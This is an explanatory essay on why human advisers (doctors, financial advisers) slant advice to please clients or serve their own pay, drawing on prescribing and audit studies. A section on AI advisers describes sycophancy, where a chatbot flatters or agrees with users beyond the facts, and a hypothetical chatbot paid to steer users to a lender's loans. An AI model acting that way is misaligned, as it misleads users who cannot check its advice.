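# When advisers are paid to please: lessons from medicine, finance and consulting for AI advisers

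## Why clients reward welcome advice over sound advice

Patients ask doctors, investors ask financial advisers and company boards ask consultants about matters they do not understand well enough to decide alone, so they cannot easily check the answers. Sound advice is what a competent adviser would give if only the client's long-run interest counted. Advisers sometimes depart from it by mistake and sometimes because doing so pays. Economists have studied the second problem in medicine and other professions since at least the 1960s. It now arises again with AI systems, which many people ask for the same kinds of advice.

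### A patient with a cold

For *Clinical Uncertainty Influences Antibiotic Prescribing for Upper Respiratory Tract Infections* (2023), Shen, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 township hospital physicians and 6 village doctors in rural Shandong, eastern China, in the summer of 2021. Viruses cause most colds, antibiotics do not act on viruses, and most patients recover without treatment. Of the 30 physicians, 23 made it clear that they understood this but still prescribed antibiotics.

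The patient feels ill and remembers that he took antibiotics for his last cold and got better. One physician described patients who ask outright for antibiotics or an intravenous injection, because that is what they do every time. Time off work is expensive, especially in the farming season, when, as one village doctor put it, the melons rot in the field and the family goes short the next year. The patient often refuses a blood test, which costs money and takes time. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics, the patient will probably recover in a few days and credit the drug, though he would have recovered without it.

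A doctor sees a patient's symptoms but, in a village clinic, has almost no equipment to find their cause. Prescribing a drug ends the visit without conflict, while refusing can lead to a complaint, questions from the hospital director and possibly a penalty. The doctor may also lose the patient, as one physician did to a colleague who was willing to prescribe. Most of the harm from an unnecessary drug comes from resistant bacteria and falls on people other than the doctor and patient.

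Not all of this prescribing is an attempt to please. Many of the doctors feared that a bacterial infection would follow the cold, and prescribed "just in case", partly to protect the patient and partly to protect themselves. Shen and colleagues regard this uncertainty as a main driver and the patient's demands as a further pressure. Interviews also cannot show how many prescriptions each motive accounts for. Elsewhere, 87.2% of the doctors who answered the survey in *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility* said that they do not yield to pressure from patients. Still, the Shandong interviews show that doctor and patient are both better off, in the short run and in their own view, when the doctor gives advice he believes to be wrong.

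### Services the buyer cannot judge

Economists sort goods by how much a buyer can find out about them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives three examples: buyers already know what petrol is and where to get it, they can inspect clothes before paying, and they learn what a wine is like by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Medical treatment and car repair are the standard cases. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. An antibiotic for a cold fits this description. In a hospital survey in Sri Lanka, *Point-prevalence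 survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center*, only 22.4% of the patients who had received an antibiotic prescription even knew they had.

How an expert can cheat depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment (a simple remedy where the customer needed an elaborate one), overtreatment (the reverse) and overcharging (billing for work the expert did not do). In their garage example, the customer cannot see the repair but pays only if the car runs afterwards. A dishonest mechanic then does a small repair and bills for a large one, because doing the large one would only add to his costs. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer overcharge in this way, but he can still earn the larger fee through overtreatment, by replacing parts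 that were sound.

Whether competition keeps experts honest is a matter of dispute, and the answer turns on the assumptions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that experts will post prices that remove the temptation to lie if three things hold:

- the customers are all alike
- it costs so much to separate diagnosis from treatment that a customer, once diagnosed, in effect stays with the same expert
- the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or the law makes the expert answer for one that was too slight.

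Chiu and Karni instead model customers who differ in how patient they are and in what a second opinion costs them, with two suppliers charging the same hourly price. They find no equilibrium without fraud. Real clients differ in both ways, which favours this more pessimistic result, but the model leaves out reputation, which might help keep a real garage honest.

These models explain cheating better than they explain flattery. They assume a customer who wants his car or his body fixed at the lowest cost and has no preference about what the expert will say, whereas the patient in Shandong arrives with a treatment already in mind.

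### Trust in place of inspection

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that nearly all the differences between the market for medical care and other markets come from uncertainty. Patients are largely buying information from doctors, and a patient who knew enough to measure the value of that information would already have it. People learn about most goods by buying them repeatedly, but nobody has a severe illness often enough to learn which doctors treat it well.

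In principle, insurance could solve this by having patients pay only according to how much they benefited. They would then have no reason to care that the doctor knew more than they did. Such insurance does not exist, and Arrow argued that other institutions fill the gap: licensing, a professional ethic, and a relationship in which the patient trusts the doctor to use his knowledge well. Instead of checking the doctor's work, the patient relies on a general belief in his ability.

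Arrow wrote that society expects a doctor's advice about further treatment to be "completely divorced from self-interest". It also expects that when a doctor certifies that someone is ill or injured, his concern for accuracy will outweigh "his desire to please his customers". But Arrow observed that insurers rely on doctors to say which treatment is necessary, and that doctors may find it convenient, or pleasing to their patients, to order costlier drugs and more frequent treatment.

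Professional norms probably protect clients better from greedy advisers than from advisers who are eager to please. Arrow pointed out that doctors avoid visible signs of profit-seeking because such signs would make patients distrust them. A doctor who gives patients what they ask for shows none of these signs. He seems attentive, and attentiveness is one of the few things about a doctor that patients can observe directly.

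### When pleasing pays

An adviser who disappoints a client risks losing business now and may gain some later if the client learns that the advice was right. Suppose an adviser candidly refuses 100 clients. Twenty leave, and 5 of those who stay eventually learn that the adviser was right and each send a friend. The adviser ends up with 15 fewer clients than a colleague who obliged everyone. These numbers are invented, but four conditions push real markets in the same direction.

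**The quality of advice is hard to observe.** Clients cannot compare the advice they get with what a better adviser would have said, so they judge it by the adviser's manner and effort, and by whether the adviser agrees with them.

**Results come late and depend on more than the advice.** A cold clears up with or without the drug. A pension fund may do well for ten years despite bad advice, or badly despite good advice. A client can learn little about the quality of advice from one outcome, and most clients see only a few.

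**Clients know immediately whether advice pleases them.** Within a day they can rate the adviser, complain or decide to come back, long before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

Clients can leave an adviser who doesn't give them what they want. The European review *Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics?* reports that general practitioners in Romania and paediatricians in Italy attributed part of the pressure they felt to prescribe to how easily patients can switch doctors. In *Knowledge and Expectations on Antibiotic Use among Older Adults in Malaysia*, 18.66% of respondents said they would go to another doctor if theirs did not prescribe an antibiotic. Most practices would notice the loss of even that minority of patients.

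Advisers stay candid when one of these conditions fails. When the buyer is an expert, the first one fails. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery, so the gap doesn't directly measure needless operations. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment that avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. Taxi drivers in Athens took passengers on significantly longer detours when the passengers seemed not to know the best route. Both findings concern experts who exploit ignorance for their own gain, so they don't show whether knowledge also protects a client who badly wants to hear a particular answer.

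Quick feedback removes the second condition, but only for mistakes that the feedback can reveal. A driver will soon find out if a mechanic wrongly said the brakes were fine, but will never know if the mechanic replaced brakes that were fine, and will be grateful that the new ones work. Even when feedback is quick, clients therefore punish advisers much more reliably for recommending too little than for recommending too much.

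Competition is meant to work by letting clients leave bad advisers, but this depends on clients being able to judge the advice they get. Clients who can't judge it leave advisers who tell them things they don't want to hear. A rule that makes switching easier could therefore improve advice in markets where clients can judge it and worsen advice in markets where they can't.

### Two failures

Client-pleasing means slanting advice towards what the client wants to hear, to win approval or repeat business. In conflicted loyalty, the adviser slants it to benefit themselves or a third party who pays them.

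A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic because the patient asked for it or because he earns a margin on the drugs he sells. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain that this cuts the link between prescribing a drug and profiting from its sale. But a doctor who earns nothing from the drug may still prescribe it to keep a patient who might otherwise go elsewhere.

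Client-pleasing and conflicted loyalty overlap, because an adviser who pleases clients usually gains by it too. But client-pleasing varies with the client's wishes, so two patients with the same cold get different treatment if one hopes for antibiotics and the other dislikes them. Conflicted loyalty varies with the adviser's pay. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite evidence that the frequency of caesarean births responds to the difference in fees between caesarean and normal deliveries. The two can also conflict, as when a surgeon paid per operation meets a patient who is afraid of surgery. An experimenter can separate them by changing the client's wishes and the adviser's pay independently.

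### AI advisers in the same market

An AI adviser is an AI system that people ask what to do about their health, money, legal position, work or relationships. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of credence goods, treats generative AI as a new participant in markets that used to consist of human experts and their customers. It cites consumer reports in which 62% to 74% of younger American adults said they use such systems to manage their finances. "Manage" could mean anything from sorting receipts to choosing investments, so these figures indicate familiarity with AI more than reliance on its advice.

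The four conditions apply to chatbots. A user who asks one about a rash or a loan usually cannot judge the answer, may not learn for months whether it was right, likes or dislikes it immediately, and can try a competitor's product within a minute. But the chatbot, unlike a human adviser, has no income to protect. The gain from a returning user goes to the developer, the company that trained the model, or to the deployer, the company that offers it to users. These may be the same firm.

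Client-pleasing by an AI system is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user more than the facts warrant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for quite different behaviours, from agreeing with false statements to taking the user's side in a personal quarrel. Whether users reward sycophancy is less settled than the human case might suggest. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) said that they were more likely to return to the agreeable model, whereas those in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not want more sycophancy than an ordinary model already gave them. The term "conflicted loyalty" can be used for AI advisers as well as human ones. It would apply if, for example, a lender paid a deployer to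 have its chatbot recommend the lender's loans.

### What a decision-maker has to ask

A corrective is a rule or arrangement meant to restore sound advice. The main candidates are changes in how advisers earn money, disclosure of conflicts, a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for another person's benefit), liability for harm, and licensing. Anyone choosing among them, for human or artificial advisers, should take the following questions in order. The cold in Shandong serves as the example.

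1. **Which failure is it?** Doctors may be prescribing because patients ask, because they profit, or because they are unsure of the diagnosis. Uncertainty is neither of the two failures, and better tests might be all that it requires.
2. **How large is it?** Some patients with a cough do need an antibiotic. What counts is the number of prescriptions beyond those that a competent doctor with no stake in the matter would write.
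3. **Which corrective addresses it?** Ending a doctor's profit on drugs will not stop patients from asking for them.
4. **What harm does the corrective do?** Several of the Shandong doctors already prescribed to stay out of trouble. Heavier penalties for a missed infection could well lead them to prescribe more.
5. **How would one know that it worked?** In 2012 China's health ministry issued a regulation to limit antibiotics to 20% of outpatient prescriptions. Shen and colleagues cite a study from 2017 in which 68% of children's visits to township hospitals in Guangxi for colds and similar infections still ended with one. The two percentages do not measure the same thing, since the limit covers patients of every kind, but nobody could take the second as a sign of success.

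## Finding out whether an adviser is disloyal or eager to please

A saver asks a financial adviser about an expensive fund, and the adviser recommends it. He may do so because he noticed that the saver wanted it, because he earns a commission on it, or because he believes it is a good fund. The saver hears the same advice in each case, but the remedy is different.

### Three weights

One way to picture the adviser's choice is to suppose that he scores each possible recommendation and makes the one with the highest score:

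score = *a* × outcome + *b* × approval + *c* × payment

Outcome is how well the client will do in the long run, as far as the adviser can tell. Approval is how much the client will like the advice when he hears it. Payment is money that depends on what the adviser recommends, such as a commission from a fund company. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are how much each of these matters to the adviser. An adviser who gives sound advice acts as if *b* and *c* were zero. Client-pleasing raises *b*, and conflicted loyalty raises *c*.

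In an invented example, a cheap fund scores 10 for outcome, 3 for approval and 0 for payment, while a costly fund scores 6, 8 and 5. An adviser who counts only the outcome recommends the cheap fund, by 10 to 6. If he gives approval the same weight as outcome and ignores payment, he recommends the costly fund, by 14 to 13. If he gives payment that weight instead and ignores approval, he also recommends the costly fund, by 11 to 10. Nobody could tell from that recommendation alone whether he had counted approval or payment.

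A fee-only adviser charges the client directly and takes no commissions, so he has no conflict of interest in the usual sense. But he still has a reason to please the client, because he collects his fee only while the client stays. Suppose he charges $1,000 a year and expects a client to stay for ten years. If contradicting the client makes him ten percentage points more likely to leave at once, candour costs the adviser about $1,000 in expected fees.

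### Why approval and payment bend advice

Economists have explained both distortions without assuming that clients are vain or that advisers are crooks. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast considered a manager who pays a worker to find something out but can check the answer only against his own rough impression. A worker who can guess that impression will shade his report towards it. A larger bonus makes him work harder but also shade his report more, so a firm that needs honest reports may do best to pay a flat wage. A client who rates his adviser is in much the same position as the manager.

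Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) is about newspapers and their readers, but its argument fits advisers well. People who are unsure how good a source is reasonably take agreement with their own views as a sign of quality. Suppose a client is 80% sure that the costly fund is the better choice. He thinks his adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a bluffer who guesses at random. He therefore expects an expert to recommend the fund 80% of the time and a bluffer 50%. If the adviser recommends it, the client's confidence that the adviser is an expert rises from 50% to 62%. If the adviser warns against it, that confidence falls to 29%. A real expert who knows that the fund is poor therefore loses credibility by saying so. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that sources slant their reports less when people also get independent evidence of the truth.

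The standard account of how payment affects advice is Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). Their adviser cares somewhat whether a product suits the client and has private information about whether it does. Without commissions, he recommends the product more likely to suit. If a costly fund pays him a commission, he might recommend it even when he thinks it is only 35% likely to be the better product. Clients still get the right recommendation when one product is clearly better for them, so the commission harms those whose cases are close.

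### A two-by-two test

An experimenter could separate the two weights by sending 400 testers with identical finances to 400 different advisers to ask about a costly fund. Half the testers would say they like the sound of the fund, and half would say they'd rather avoid it. The experimenter would also choose at random which advisers earn a commission on it. The table gives invented figures for how often the advisers recommend the fund.

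| | Client leans against the fund | Client leans towards the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser earns no commission | 10% | 35% |
| Adviser earns a commission | 40% | 65% |

The client's leaning adds 25 percentage points across each row, which is the effect of pleasing. The commission adds 30 points down each column. If clients lean each way equally often, banning commissions would cut the average rate from 52.5% to 22.5%. The 25-point gap between the two kinds of client would remain.

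Such a test only works if the fund is wrong for everyone. If a client says he likes risky funds, an adviser who takes that preference into account may be doing his job. The experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a costly fund that holds the same shares as a cheap one, because no preference about risk could justify recommending the costly one.

The two effects add up in this example, but in practice one could change the size of the other. If advisers on commission recommended the fund to 85% of the clients who leaned towards it, the client's leaning would add 45 points with a commission and 25 without. That would suggest advisers use the client's wishes as an excuse to sell. Finally, the test needs many visits. With 100 visits for each combination of pay and client leaning, chance alone could shift the estimate of each effect by about 9 points either way, and with 25 visits by about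 17.

Researchers can choose what their testers say but can rarely choose how a real adviser is paid, so they mostly have to infer the effect of pay from which advice would have earned the adviser more.

### Undercover clients in Boston

An audit study is an experiment in which trained testers pose as clients with assigned traits and record the advice they get. Researchers had long used the method to detect discrimination in hiring and housing. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, used it to test whether financial advisers correct or reinforce their clients' mistakes about investing.

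In a fuller draft of the same paper, Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010) describe 284 visits in the Boston area between April and August 2008. The testers, college-educated men and women, studied an online manual on finance, trained by video conference and took a test, which about a tenth of them failed. Each then phoned an assigned adviser, asked for help with retirement savings of about $50,000 or $100,000, and met the adviser for about an hour. Testers then had 24 hours to complete a questionnaire and received no pay until they had. Neither they nor the firm that supplied them knew why the researchers had chosen the particular portfolios.

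The researchers randomly assigned each tester one of four portfolios, two of which contained a well-known mistake. Some testers held 30% of their money in a single sector that had done well the year before and wanted to find others like it, a habit known as return chasing. Others held 30% in their own employer's shares and spoke well of the company, although they could lose both their jobs and their savings if it had a setback. A third group held a low-cost, diversified mix of bonds and index funds, which track a market. The rest held only a bank deposit and expressed no opinion. The researchers compared how advisers reacted to the other three groups with how they treated return chasers.

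| Tester's portfolio | Visits | To please the client | To earn more fees | What advisers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's winning sector | 103 | Go along | Go along | Gave it more support than either portfolio below |
| Employer's shares | 62 | Leave alone | Sell and reinvest | Encouraged it 17 points less often; discouraged it about as often |
| Index funds and bonds | 49 | Leave alone | Switch to costlier funds | Encouraged it 28 points less often; discouraged it 40 points more often |
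| Bank deposit | 70 | No view to please | Sell costlier funds | Recommended actively managed funds 32 points more often |

The testers with index funds provide the best evidence of conflicted loyalty. Their portfolio was close to what a finance textbook recommends, and they seemed content with it, so an adviser who wanted either to help them or to please them had reason to leave it alone. Only fees gave advisers a reason to change it. Advisers still tried to move these clients into actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more. The researchers estimated that switching would have cost about one percentage point a year, which would shrink the final sum by about 24% over 30 years.

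The advisers first reacted favourably to the index portfolio more often than to the return chasers' portfolio, but then advised the client to move out of it. A client who judged the advisers by their manner would not have noticed anything wrong.

We can infer less about motive from return chasing, because an adviser who went along with it both pleased the client and earned fees from the extra trading. Advisers also supported return chasing less than the paper's summary suggests. In the 206 visits where testers brought a strategy and recorded the response, advisers encouraged them to put more into it only 27 times. Even if all 27 involved return chasers, that would be about a quarter of the return-chasing visits. Advisers suggested some kind of change in 139 of the 206 visits, so they were willing to contradict people, but they failed to steer them towards cheaper funds.

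Employer shares offer the best test of whether advisers try to please clients. Selling them would have made the client safer and earned the adviser a fee, so the client's attachment to the company was the only obstacle. Advisers gave the holding little encouragement, but they argued against it no more than they argued against return chasing. They were also 20 percentage points less likely to suggest actively managed funds to these clients than to return chasers. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that advisers avoided criticising the client's employer, which might have made them less credible, but also that they took these clients for cautious people who would not want such funds. The study's 62 visits are too few to tell which explanation is right, so the evidence for pleasing is much weaker than the evidence for self-interest.

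Across all 284 visits, advisers recommended actively managed funds in 142 and index funds in 21. They often brought up fees themselves but tended to play them down. In 200 of the visits, the testers still said they would go back to the adviser with their own money, although they had some training in finance and the advice had mostly failed to correct the mistakes they were acting out.

ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation that worked on the study, sorted the four portfolios in *Redefining "Suitable" Financial Advice* (2018) by whether each one helped or harmed the client and the adviser. That grid looks like the two-by-two test above, but it crosses the adviser's gain with the client's interest and leaves out the client's wishes. The researchers also had no comparable group of advisers without commissions. They could show that the advice moved with the adviser's likely income, but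 not how much of the movement would stop if the income did.

### Were they advisers at all?

Financial planners can fairly object that the testers mostly met salespeople. Most of the advisers they visited worked on commission for banks or retail investment firms, and many had no duty to put the client first, only to recommend something "suitable". The researchers largely left out independent advisers who charge by the hour, because they considered them too expensive for clients with this much to invest. They also did not separate advisers with a professional planning qualification from those without one. On this view, the study only confirmed that salespeople try to sell products, which was already known. Part of the higher charge on an active fund also pays for advice, and a client who kept his index funds might have had to pay an adviser separately.

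This objection limits the study's results to commission-paid staff who serve ordinary savers. But these are the people a saver with $50,000 is likely to meet. They call themselves financial advisers, and a client who cannot judge their advice probably cannot judge whether they deserve the title either.

Better-regulated advisers seem to have done better. In her statement to the *Middle Class Economics Forum* (2015), Schoar reported that advisers with a fiduciary duty were less likely than brokers to move people out of index funds or reinforce their mistakes. She repeated the point in her 2025 slides, *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, when the sample had grown to 456 visits in Boston and New York. Advisers in that sample recommended index funds in 10% of visits and active funds in 50%. Schoar gave no figures in either source for the difference between fiduciaries and brokers. Even with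 figures, the difference would not show the effect of fiduciary duty alone, because the two groups may also differ in training, pay and the kind of person who joins them.

The same slides describe an experiment on whether clients force advisers to please them. Schoar recruited people through employers around Boston, recorded whether they favoured active or passive investing, and showed each a randomly chosen video of an adviser arguing for one or the other. People who knew a lot about finance gave higher ratings to the adviser who argued for passive investing and lower ratings to the one who tried to talk them out of it. People who knew little rated all the advice similarly, and either video could sway them. This only partly fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument. It also weakens the excuse that clients force advisers to give bad advice, since the clients who most need correcting did not seem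 to mark down an adviser who corrected them. However, they were watching a video and had none of their own money at stake.

### Two kinds of pay in Hong Kong

A study in Hong Kong is closer to the two-by-two test, because two kinds of firm there give financial advice and earn their money differently. Securities firms trade directly on the stock exchange and keep the whole commission. Financial planning firms must pass clients' orders to a broker and keep only part of the commission, but they also earn commissions on many other products. In 2018 and 2019, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, sent testers to all 65 local firms that served ordinary investors. The researchers varied whether the testers seemed confident, how much risk they would accept, and whether they preferred local or international investments.

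To judge advice by a standard that did not depend on the client's tastes, the researchers counted it as poor if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, or only local ones. Both expose the client to risks for which investors earn no extra return, so even a client who enjoys risk would do better with something else. Advisers at securities firms recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, and those at planning firms in 25%. The 16-point difference is consistent with what the firms earn from trading. Random assignment rules out differences between the clients as the cause, but people who choose to work at a securities firm may differ from planners in other ways.

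The study also suggests a limit on how far advisers go to please clients. In the model that Bhattacharya and colleagues use to explain their results, an adviser leans towards what the client seems to want, because clients who dislike the advice do not return. Clients who can recognise bad advice also leave, so the adviser panders most to those he thinks will not notice. At planning firms, women were more likely than men to receive poor advice, especially if they had signalled confidence, a taste for risk or a preference for local investments. The researchers think advisers expected women to know less about finance. They did not measure advisers' beliefs, but their explanation accounts for why securities firms, which gave worse advice overall, treated men and women alike.

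### Sincere error

An adviser who gives no weight to approval or payment can still give bad advice if he misjudges the outcome. One way to find out whether misjudgment explains bad advice is to look at how the adviser invests his own money. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) did this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, using records from two large Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013. The records covered the accounts of almost 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers.

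The advisers invested much as they told their clients to. Both groups chased returns, put their money in too few kinds of investment and strongly preferred actively managed funds. The advisers' own funds charged 2.43% a year on average, and their clients' funds charged 2.36%. After costs, each group earned about 3 percentage points a year less than it should have for the risk it took. This was true of the advisers even when their returns included the commissions they earned on their own purchases.

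Two further results suggest that the advice came from the advisers' beliefs. When an adviser died, retired or resigned, his firm usually passed all his clients to someone else, which made it possible to separate the adviser's influence from the client's own habits. The identity of a client's adviser was the best single predictor of how that client traded. Traits such as age, income and risk tolerance explained only 1% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the firm raised this to 1.1%, and adding the individual adviser raised it to 16.5%. Advisers who chased returns for themselves also tended to have clients who did.

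The advisers probably didn't buy expensive funds just so that they could tell clients they held the same ones. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he chose to show it to them, and advisers kept investing in the same way after they had left the industry, when they had nobody left to persuade. The average adviser would also have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit at their expense.

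This casts doubt on the clearest result from Boston. An adviser who believes that active funds do better will move a client out of index funds whether or not he gains by it. The Canadian advisers were licensed, which weakens Bhattacharya and colleagues' argument that ignorance was an unlikely explanation in Hong Kong because every adviser there had passed a licensing exam.

Sincere error is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft by Linnainmaa and his co-authors, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisers earned. The two firms also managed only about 5% of the money in their part of the Canadian market. Pay may also shape belief over time, because an industry that relies on commissions will tend to attract people who think its products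 are good and give them little reason to find out otherwise. The small difference between the two firms does not rule this out, because both paid their advisers by commission. If pay does shape belief in this way, ending commissions could improve advisers' beliefs, but only slowly, as new advisers replaced existing ones.

A duty of loyalty requires an adviser to treat the client's money as he would his own, and most of these advisers already did. Disclosing a commission warns the client of a motive that may not have affected the advice. Candour doesn't help either, because a candid adviser will pass on his mistake with more conviction. Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that commission bans and fiduciary rules may lower the cost of advice by less than governments hope.

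In the invented test, sincere error would appear among the 10% of clients who were sold the costly fund even though they did not want it and the adviser earned nothing from it. Reducing that figure requires changing what advisers know, by training them better or checking their recommendations against what a competent adviser would have said. The Canadian results suggest how much clients could gain. Clients of advisers whose own investments ranked in the bottom tenth before fees earned 1.2% a year less than clients of advisers in the top tenth.

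## Checking what a satisfaction score rewards: patients and prescribing

Audit studies are slow and costly, so most organisations judge their advisers by satisfaction scores, which are clients' ratings of the service. They use these scores to rank, pay or train advisers. Medicine is a good field for studying what the scores reward, because researchers can compare them with records of what doctors prescribed.

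Critics of patient ratings often conflate three claims: that patients give better ratings to doctors who prescribe what they want, that doctors believe this, and that doctors prescribe more because they are scored. Each could be true without the others, and each calls for a different response. For instance, if doctors merely overestimate how much patients mind a refusal, showing them the figures might be enough.

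### How ratings came to affect pay

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has patients surveyed after they leave hospital. The survey, called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS), asks, for example, how often nurses listened and doctors explained things clearly. At first, hospitals lost money only if they failed to report their results. Since 2012, Medicare has also paid them partly according to those results, under a programme called value-based purchasing. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* lists higher HCAHPS scores among the things that earn a hospital more money.

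Individual doctors are mostly rated through other surveys, many run by private companies such as Press Ganey. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reports that health plans use survey results to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses. Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, a large health system, counts an average of 9 or more out of 10 as favourable. It uses this cut-off to help decide doctors' financial incentives, their hospital credentials and whether they can become partners, according to *Satisfaction With Care After Reducing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Sharp and colleagues, 2018).

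Such a bonus gives even doctors who don't care about being liked a financial reason to please patients, but the employer created that incentive and can remove it.

The HCAHPS survey used to include questions about how often patients' pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. As opioid deaths rose, doctors and hospitals objected that these questions pressured them to prescribe opioids. In 2016 Medicare decided to remove the questions from its payment formula, although it said it knew of no study linking them to prescribing. In January 2018 it replaced them on the survey with questions about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. It dropped those too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019.

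A doctor can raise a score for pain control by prescribing a stronger drug. The replacement questions were better designed for the purpose because they covered talking about pain, which a doctor can do without prescribing anything.

### Satisfied patients and early deaths

The best-known evidence against satisfaction scores comes from Fenton and colleagues. They used a national survey that followed 51,946 American adults for two years each between 2000 and 2007, and compared patients' satisfaction in the first year with their care in the second. Health care spending was 8.8% higher for the most satisfied quarter of patients than for the least satisfied quarter, and prescription drug spending was 9.1% higher. The most satisfied quarter also had 12% higher odds of being admitted to hospital.

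The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 of these people, of whom 1,396 died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Fenton and colleagues suggested that satisfied patients might be getting more unnecessary treatment and being harmed by it.

The analysis adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care. Before adjustment, the most satisfied patients cost $4,729 a year and the least satisfied $4,646, a difference of under 2%. The gap is larger after adjustment because satisfied patients reported better health, and should therefore have cost less. It is hard to know from a questionnaire whether they really were that much healthier.

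Illness could explain the extra deaths among the most satisfied patients if seriously ill people get more attention from their doctors and appreciate it. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding people in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases. The extra risk rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But death rates in the two middle groups barely differed from those of the least satisfied, so risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

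A later analysis of the same survey gives more support to the sceptics. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* separated deaths that medical care can prevent from deaths that it can't. Satisfaction significantly predicted only the deaths that care could not have prevented. Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient was related to mortality. We would expect both results if doctors give more time to dying patients. The analysis doesn't rule out Fenton's explanation, because harm from needless treatment may not be counted as a "preventable" death. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single year's rating is a doubtful guide to how someone's doctors treated them over the next four years.

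Four of the five questions were about listening, explaining, respect and time, and the fifth asked for an overall rating. None asked whether the doctor had given the patient what they wanted. So even if the link with mortality is real, it doesn't show that giving patients what they want makes them more likely to die.

Other researchers have found that satisfaction and good care go together. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reviewed studies linking better patient experiences to better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) concluded from dozens of studies that the association is either positive or absent. RAND, a research organisation, helped develop these surveys and has an interest in defending them. The larger problem is that most of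 this evidence is observational too, so good hospital management may explain both the better care and the better patient experiences.

Both sides could be right about different visits. On most visits the patient wants what a competent doctor would recommend, and a doctor who listens and explains will earn good ratings and give good care. The score can reward worse care only when the patient wants something a competent doctor would not recommend.

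### When the doctor says no

To see what a score rewards in those cases, researchers have to compare patients who got what they wanted with patients who didn't. Jerant and several co-authors did this in 2018 at a single primary care office. *Satisfaction with Health Care Among Prescription Opioid Recipients* (Jerant, Agnoli and Franks, 2020) summarises their finding that patients whose doctor denied their request for pain medication were less satisfied than patients whose doctor granted it. Everyone in that comparison had asked, so differences between people who ask for drugs and people who don't cannot explain the result. But doctors don't refuse at random, and they may turn down patients they already distrust or who are already unhappy.

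Antibiotics for colds are a clearer case, because almost nobody with a cold needs them. In England, Ashworth and colleagues compared about 7,800 general practices, which had issued 33.7 million antibiotic prescriptions. *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015), a report by MDDUS, which defends doctors against legal claims, gives the main results. Of 13 measures of prescribing, antibiotic volume was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction. A practice that prescribed 25% less could expect a satisfaction score only 0.5% to 1% lower, but it would fall 3 to 6 places out of 100 in the national ranking because practices had such similar scores. Ashworth's team compared whole practices, so they couldn't tell whether the dissatisfied patients were the ones who had gone without antibiotics.

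Telemedicine companies can match each rating to a visit. Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) studied one telemedicine service in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*. According to HealthExec, the sample was 8,437 visits with 85 doctors, who prescribed an antibiotic in 66.1% of the visits. Patients who got an antibiotic were more satisfied.

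*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at Included Health, a company that trains its clinicians to avoid needless antibiotics and to explain why. It covered 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis in 2021 and 2022, and excluded patients with any other condition that might call for an antibiotic.

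| What the patient received | Rated visits | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |
| Another drug, such as a cough medicine | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |

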